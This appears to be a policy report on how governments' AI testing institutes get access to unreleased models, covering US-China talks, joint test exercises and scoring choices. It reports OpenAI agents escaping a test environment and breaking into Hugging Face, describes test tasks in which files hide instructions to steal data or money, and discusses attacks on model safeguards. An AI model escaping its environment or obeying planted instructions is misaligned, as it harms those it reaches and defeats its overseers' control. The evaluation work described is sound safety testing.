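OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies outside China that are majority-owned by Chinese firms, arguing that Chinese law could force them to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services. The same argument would apply more directly to a Chinese institute with government backing.

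The labs also accuse Chinese developers of copying their models through distillation. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in early 2025, and in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold some 16 million exchanges with its models. Anthropic's evidence came from its own records, which outsiders can't check. The risk of distillation is a stronger reason to police customers than to exclude testers, because an evaluation needs far fewer answers than distillation does, and a lab that keeps logs would notice an institute collecting millions of them.

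The bans have not kept Chinese state hackers away from Western models. RUSI cites Anthropic's account of a case in late 2025, when a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. With an unreleased model, the group could have started earlier and perhaps faced no safeguards.

America's allies have lost access partly because of its rivalry with China. The June export directive relied partly on a rule aimed at countries such as China and Russia, yet it also barred British testers. Officials may worry that China could steal a model from an ally with poor security, but they have not publicly given this as the reason for denying access to any particular institute.

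### China's association

The China AI Safety and Development Association has no clear equivalent of the testing teams at US CAISI and UK AISI. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition that represents China abroad and advises the government. The association lists its address at Tsinghua University, and its leading figures include Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Its leaders say it has government support, but its exact relationship with the state is unclear.

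As of June 2025, the association did not test models itself, but several of its members did, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. They checked models for answers that the Chinese government considers harmful to the country's image, and for dangers such as advice on making toxic chemicals. Singer and colleagues found that the nature and quality of this work were sometimes unclear.

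A lab that wanted to work with China's institute would first have to decide which member to deal with. American officials would find the China Center for Information Industry Development, a body under the industry ministry, especially hard to accept because it also does work for the military industry, including what it calls testing services.

China does not belong to the international network of government AI institutes, which launched in November 2024. China's AI safety association appeared three months later. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) describes it as China's attempt to join international discussions after being left out. The lack of an official institute in 2024 can't fully explain China's absence, because *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, an earlier paper by Elmgren and Guest, had already identified government-linked Chinese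 bodies that did similar work to the British and American institutes. Membership would not necessarily have given China access to models before release, since Japan, Korea, Singapore and Canada are members and have no known access.

### Early access between the rivals and inside China

There is no public evidence that an American lab has given a Chinese body an unreleased model, or that a Chinese developer has given one to the US or UK institute. The two institutes' test of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 does not show such access. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The institutes published their results on 23 July, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They did not explain how they got access, but said that the way the model was hosted had limited them to a selection of cyber tests.

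Chinese authorities examine some models before launch. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials of the Cyberspace Administration were testing models from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot with batches of questions, many on politically sensitive subjects, and reviewing the training data. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public can't easily refuse. This is a form of pre-release access, but its main purpose is to control what the model tells the public. It is less clear whether any Chinese body gets early access to test models for hacking or biological misuse.

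### Testing Chinese models after release

Many Chinese models have public weights, so foreign institutes do not need permission to test them. UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro without using the developers' services, so its questions did not pass through the developers' computers.

US CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the month of its release, and judged it the most capable Chinese model then available. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. UK AISI found the same model five months behind on short cyber tasks. The two results are compatible because the American figure also covered abilities other than cyber.

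The joint test found that Kimi K3 was an improvement but still well behind the strongest models. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the strongest models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models.

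Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not block the attempts. This came just over three months after Mythos Preview reached Anthropic's partners. Kimi K3 was much less reliable than Mythos Preview at the same attack, but anyone would soon be able to download it.

UK AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. It measured a gap of four to seven months for earlier models, but warned that open models might not match the latest advances as quickly. ENISA waited three months for Mythos 5, which would be 40% to 75% of its time to prepare if the gap stayed the same. Competition from China is therefore a reason to give friendly defenders strong cyber models quickly, as well as a reason to guard those models.

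### Should the United States share risk findings with China?

The best case for sharing with China is that it could help both governments handle AI accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. If similar agents broke into a Chinese hospital's network, Beijing might mistake it for an American attack unless Washington quickly explained what had happened.

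Americans would also benefit if Chinese developers tested their models better, because people all over the world download Chinese models. The United States could explain how to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and it wouldn't have to hand over an American model to do so. US institutes already publish some of their testing methods.

A good test of hacking skill can also help a developer train a model to hack better. A report on a model's weaknesses is dangerous until those weaknesses are fixed. Neither the US nor the Chinese government can easily check whether the other is withholding findings.

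Distrust has also hampered past talks. When American and Chinese officials met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side treated fears of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to limit a capability as "a trap". The two countries still agreed that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

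American politics was another obstacle, though a weaker one than it looked in May 2026. That month Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI policy centre in Washington, saw almost no support among US policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI. By September the two governments had agreed to hold regular talks on AI risks.

The objections to sharing are strong for unreleased models, ways around safeguards and lists of unpatched flaws, all of which an opponent could use immediately. They are much weaker for accident warnings and general advice on testing.

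### What the September agreement covers

On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of these talks. Leaving out export controls may have helped them avoid a repeat of 2024.

The US and Chinese governments announced an agreement on AI at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States that week. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official texts, which provide for a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. Neither quoted passage mentions access to models or the national institutes.

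Bessent went further on 10 November, when he said he expected the US and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Testers could then compare methods, but he did not suggest that either country would test the other's models.

The two governments set the next round for 27 November and prepared for it in their existing trade talks, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. But on 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers, and China objected. Three days later, Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI safety risks, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times.

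The governments still have to decide what counts as an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo suggests an alert might follow if an AI agent gains unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, if it happened in China, would probably count under Triolo's description but perhaps not under Chan's.

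Triolo also thinks that each country would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The White House task force took a step towards this in October. He suggested that technical staff at existing safety institutions could run the channel, which might bring US CAISI into regular contact with a Chinese counterpart. But he warned that the channel would last only if both sides protected sensitive information. Even a short alert that an agent had escaped from a lab might reveal what an unreleased model can do.

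## Whether joint testing can replace separate access

Several governments could share one test of an unreleased model instead of each asking the lab for a separate one. The lab would deal with fewer testers, and institutes without early access would still learn what the model can do. The British and American institutes have tested unreleased models together since 2024, but those tests relied on each institute having its own access. A wider network of institutes has held three joint exercises, which appear to have used only models that were already public.

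### British and American joint tests

The two governments signed a memorandum on AI safety on 1 April 2024. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) describes it as a partnership between their institutes. In a written statement to the UK Parliament (2024), the technology secretary said the institutes would develop shared methods and infrastructure for evaluations and hold at least one joint exercise on a "publicly accessible model". The plan did not depend on early access, which neither institute could yet count on.

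In June, UK AISI shared its pre-release results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the American institute, which had no agreement with Anthropic until August. This is the clearest known case of one institute's access standing in for another's. Anthropic mentioned the sharing in its description of the model, which suggests it did not object. Once the American institute had its own agreement, it tested the next version itself.

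That version was an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024. Before its release, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested it jointly (US AISI was the earlier name of US CAISI). They did not split the subjects between them. Both institutes covered all four, using different tests:

| Subject | American test | British test |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Part of LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions on practical research | Results withheld |
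| Hacking | Cybench, a public set of challenges | Public and privately developed tasks, such as finding software flaws and planning attacks |
| Software and AI development | MLAgentBench, a public set of machine-learning tasks | Tasks in reasoning, software and AI development |
| Safeguards | HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests | Several known methods of attack |

MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) called this parallel testing, which is a better description than "joint" because Anthropic still had to give the model to two institutes. The benefit was that the testers could improve each other's methods and compare interpretations. They sent Anthropic their initial findings before the release and published a single report four weeks after it.

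The testers also needed time to make their tests work with the new model. They first tried a small set of tasks, read the results by hand and corrected prompts or software that had held the model back. They ran the full set only after that, and they still found a few bugs in the tasks at the last stage. An institute that received only a score would have to trust that someone had done this work properly.

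In December, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a similar report on OpenAI's o1, without the safeguards tests. o1 ranked first in the American hacking tests but not in the British ones. If only one institute had tested it, readers would have had less reason to doubt the result.

The two institutes were still working together in July 2026, when they assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 a week after its release.

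### The Network

The United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024 and was its first chair. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union (represented by its AI Office), France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name left out "safety", which the American and British institutes had already dropped from theirs.

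US CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, so the United States was still in the Network after the coordinator changed. According to NIST, the centre promised in February 2026 to keep advocating for "U.S. interests" there, as well as for rigorous measurement.

The Network met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guidance document. Its members planned to work next on guidance for testing AI agents, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The Network does not appear to have announced a fourth joint exercise.

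Some members also work in pairs. On 8 and 9 October 2026, about 30 people from Japan and South Korea attended the first joint technical workshop of the two countries' institutes. The Korean side presented its work on attacking models that handle images as well as text.

### Three exercises

The Network's exercises became more demanding each time, moving from questions and answers to agents that use software tools.

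| Date | Institutes | Models | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Led by the US, the UK and Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | General knowledge, invented answers and use of several languages |
| February 2025 | Led by Singapore, Japan and the UK, with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and Korea | Two models with public weights | Harmful requests in ten languages |
| July 2025 | The same nine members, with Singapore and the UK leading | One closed and one open model in the fraud and leak tests | Fraud and leaks of private data in nine languages, and hacking |

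The November 2024 exercise was a pilot that tested Llama 3.1. Meta had released the model with public weights that July, so any institute could have tested it alone.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) presented the second exercise in Paris on 11 and 12 February 2025. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, tested whether the models refused requests involving violent crime, other crime, privacy and intellectual property, and tried to get around the safeguards. The strength of the safeguards varied by language and type of harm. The reliability of the AI models used to judge the answers varied in the same way, so people still had to check their judgments.

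The United States helped lead the pilot, but it is not on the list of participants in the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) or on the list for the July exercise. The Australian government says the United States did attend the Network's meeting that month. So the US government, which has the most control over access to American models, was still talking to the other members but apparently no longer testing with them in these exercises.

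*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the July 2025 exercise in detail. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks, which used 79 tasks for each subject. Most came from public test sets, but Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks. In some tasks the user openly asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others the user's request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money.

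The institutes translated the tasks into eight languages, and native speakers checked the translations. Singapore then ran the tests with its own software, Moonshot, and gave the other institutes instructions for marking the results. France and Korea ran variations of their own. Two other AI models marked the agents' work, and human markers checked their marking.

UK AISI led the hacking tests. The EU's AI Office was one of the three members that ran them, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The office therefore had some experience testing agents a year before its enforcement powers began.

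Seah and colleagues do not name the models, but one of the two agents had public weights. The other was closed. The report cites its developer's description of its language skills and does not mention early access, so it was very probably publicly available too.

The institutes were more interested in how to test agents than in the scores. An agent's tools contain code, which does not translate like ordinary text, so the institutes followed programmers' usual practice in each language as far as they could. They also wrote the simulated tools by hand, because a language model imitating the tools could respond differently each time. The simulated tools could not harm anyone, but they made the test less realistic.

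### Why two institutes can get different scores

Institutes can disagree about a model even when they are looking at the same answers. Suppose they give an agent 100 innocent tasks that contain hidden harmful instructions. The agent does 55 safely, refuses 15 and follows the hidden instruction in 20. A technical fault ruins the other 10.

The July 2025 exercise counted a refusal of an innocent task as a failure. It also divided the number of passes by the total number of tasks, including any that testers could not judge. Other rules would be just as reasonable:

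| Scoring rule | Calculation | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| The exercise's rule | 55 of 100 | 55% |
| Leave out technical faults | 55 of 90 | 61% |
| Count refusals as safe | 70 of 100 | 70% |
| Do both | 70 of 90 | 78% |

These figures are invented, but testers do have to choose how to count a refusal. An institute worried about theft might count it as safe, because the thief gets nothing, while a ministry that wants to buy an AI assistant would probably count it as a failure.

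Test settings can make an even bigger difference. In the 2024 Claude test, the American institute asked questions about DNA and protein sequences. Without software tools, the model did significantly worse than human experts, but with tools it outperformed them. Two institutes that each tested a different one of these settings would have reached opposite conclusions.

The number of attempts also affects the result. A model with a 20% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. The model would look much weaker if a tester reported single attempts than if the tester gave credit for any success in ten.

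Translation can also distort the results. A translator might choose a milder word for a crime and make a harmful request look innocent. If the model then answered, the institute could wrongly conclude that the model's safeguards were weaker in that language. The models used to judge the answers can also be unreliable. The developer of one judge in the July exercise claimed support only for English. To check how reliable the judges were, the institutes measured how often their verdicts on whether the agent had passed differed from those of human markers.

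*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, addresses some of these problems. It recommends that evaluators always use the same scoring rules when they compare models, but it allows prompts and settings to vary with the purpose of the test. Testers should hold the prompt constant to find out whether it works better with one model than another, and adapt it to each model to find out the most that each can do.

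For the Claude test, the institutes designed their agents to work particularly well with Claude models because they wanted to avoid underestimating the new one. They warn in their report that, because of this adaptation, small differences between Claude and OpenAI's models might be arbitrary.

The guidance applies to tests that software can mark automatically. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of agents and studies of how much a model helps a person do harm. UK AISI's most important pre-release work is largely safeguard attacks and agent tests, so the Network has made the least progress on common rules for the tests that would be most useful to share.

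### Accepting another institute's results

Institutes could agree to rely on each other's findings. For example, if UK AISI had tested a model for biological misuse, Canada's institute could accept the result instead of asking the lab for another test.

Other countries currently have no approval to recognise. The American and British institutes warned in their Claude report that their results did not show whether the model was safe or appropriate to release. Recognition would matter more in the EU, where a British test might already meet some of a lab's duties under the Code of Practice. If the AI Office announced that it would accept such tests, European testers would not have to repeat them.

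The AI Office would still need enough detail to judge the test, and UK AISI might not be free to provide it. In Seoul, Canada's institute argued for as much openness about evaluations as possible, except for dangerous test questions and methods of getting around safeguards. A second institute would need those details to check the most worrying results. Canada and Australia can receive sensitive British reports through the Five Eyes alliance. France, Japan, Kenya, Korea and Singapore would need another secure arrangement, and the lab would have to agree to it.

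The countries might not want the same tests, either. Kenya presumably wrote its own fraud tasks because the existing ones missed something it cared about. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that some uses of AI, especially in critical infrastructure, will need "sovereign assurance", in which domestic firms evaluate the model. A government that takes this view of its power grid is unlikely to rely on a foreign institute's evaluation of a model used there. It might still accept foreign test results on a model's hacking ability, which depends much less on the country.

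The US government has less reason to object to sharing findings than to sharing models, because a report does not let anyone use the model. But a British report could reveal what an unreleased American model can do, or contain details that the lab gave UK AISI in confidence. American results could be harder to share because the cyber tests under Executive Order 14409 are classified, and even Britain might receive only a summary of the results.

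Recent agreements move towards common methods but do not go as far as recognising other countries' test results. In October 2026 Britain and Canada promised to develop compatible standards so that each could recognise good "AI security practices", according to the Cabinet Office. This covers practices, not the results of testing a particular model. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), governments, researchers and companies make a broader promise to create a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards and tools. Non-sensitive results would go into a public directory, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

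The directory could be useful to institutes that now get very little, but it would leave out the sensitive findings. Britain and the United States, the two countries whose institutes regularly test unreleased models, also did not sign the agreement. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the six countries that signed as France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Britain's prime minister and the US treasury secretary only joined the discussions. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, also took part and supported closer exchanges on evaluation, but she stressed that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models.

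### Sharing a secure test site

Governments could instead build a secure site where testers from several institutes use the same model. The lab would have to approve one building and one set of computers rather than nine of each. Each institute could ask its own questions and change its approach after seeing the answers, which it can't do with another institute's report.

This would suit attacks on safeguards particularly well, because attackers usually have to adapt their questions to the model's replies. A Korean tester might notice a hesitant reply to one phrase, try a local expression with the same meaning and build on the response. British and Korean testers working at the same site could also combine a weakness one had found with a method the other knew.

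A shared site would not create more time before launch. Giving each of the Network's nine non-American members even two days in turn would take 18 working days, so a smaller group, or a different group for each model, would be more realistic.

The testers might also want to hide their work from each other and from the lab. The American agencies could not ask classified questions in front of foreign visitors, so they would probably keep their own site. The AI Office might want the lab's logs switched off, while the lab would need those logs to detect theft. A system that kept each institute's questions separate and recorded only what is needed for security might satisfy everyone, but the lab would have to trust someone else to run it.

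American consent would be hardest to get for a site that held the model's weights. Sending the weights to a site in Britain could count as exporting technology, and showing that technology to a Japanese or Korean visitor there might need further permission. A site in California would have the same problem, because the rule on deemed exports could apply to foreign visitors. The export directive of June 2026 would have barred the foreign testers from either site.

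A safer design would keep the weights on the lab's American servers and let visitors use the model through a secure connection, which is harder to call an export. But officials could still ask the lab to cut the connection for political reasons, and the lab would have little incentive to offend them for the sake of nine institutes, most of which it had not worked with before.

### Letting one institute test for the others

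A lab would take on the least burden by giving the model to a single foreign institute, which would then run tests for the others. The July 2025 exercise partly worked this way. Singapore ran the fraud and leak tests, while institutes elsewhere supplied translations and marked the agents' answers. The markers needed a record of what the agents had done but did not need to operate the model themselves.

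UK AISI would be the obvious choice to test an unreleased model for other governments. It already has pre-release access, and several other institutes know its Inspect software. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it could be an "honest broker" in technical research because it does not belong to either AI superpower. The same reputation would help it test for other governments, though they did not propose that role.

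Suppose Korea wanted to know whether a new model would help people commit fraud in Korean. Its institute could send UK AISI 200 requests and a set of scoring rules. UK AISI would run the requests through the unreleased model, with the model's normal safeguards on, and give the answers to Korean specialists to mark. Before launch, the lab could correct the weaknesses the specialists found. It would not have to set up a new account or explain its systems to another team.

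The lab would have to decide how much of the result could leave Britain. If it allowed UK AISI to share only a score, Korea might learn that the model had answered 20 of the 200 requests, but not whether the answers were dangerous. The full answers would be much more useful, but they could reveal how the safeguards worked. Korean staff could avoid this problem by marking the answers at UK AISI's offices. The staff exchanges that Britain and Canada are considering could allow this between those two countries.

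Korea would also have to share its test questions with the British institute. The questions would usually pass through the lab's own computers, and the lab might later train its model on them. Korea could keep some questions back and use them after launch to check whether any improvement was real.

UK AISI would also have to choose between its own tests and other countries'. It could run a list of 200 questions quickly, but a long hacking test would take time away from British work. If a lab gave it only a few days, British ministers would expect it to examine the risks to Britain first. Foreign governments could pay for extra staff, but that would not extend the testing period before launch.

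US officials might accept delegation more readily than nine separate agreements, because only one foreign institute would handle the model, and they already know that institute. They might still object if answers from an American lab's unreleased model reached several other governments through Britain. The lab's terms with UK AISI would therefore need to list the countries that could receive results, and the lab might ask US officials about each one.

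Such an arrangement would also leave every participating country dependent on British access. The White House's September 2026 request to keep new models from UK AISI would have stopped the Korean, Canadian and Japanese tests as well.
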